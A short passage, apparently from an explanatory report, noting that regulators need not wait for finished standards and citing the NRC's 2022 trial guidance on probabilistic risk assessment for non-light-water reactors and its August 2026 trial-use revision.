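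A regulator wouldn't have to wait for a finished standard. In March 2022, the NRC issued trial guidance for reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant, a group that includes many new designs. Its August 2026 revision, *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), is also for trial use.
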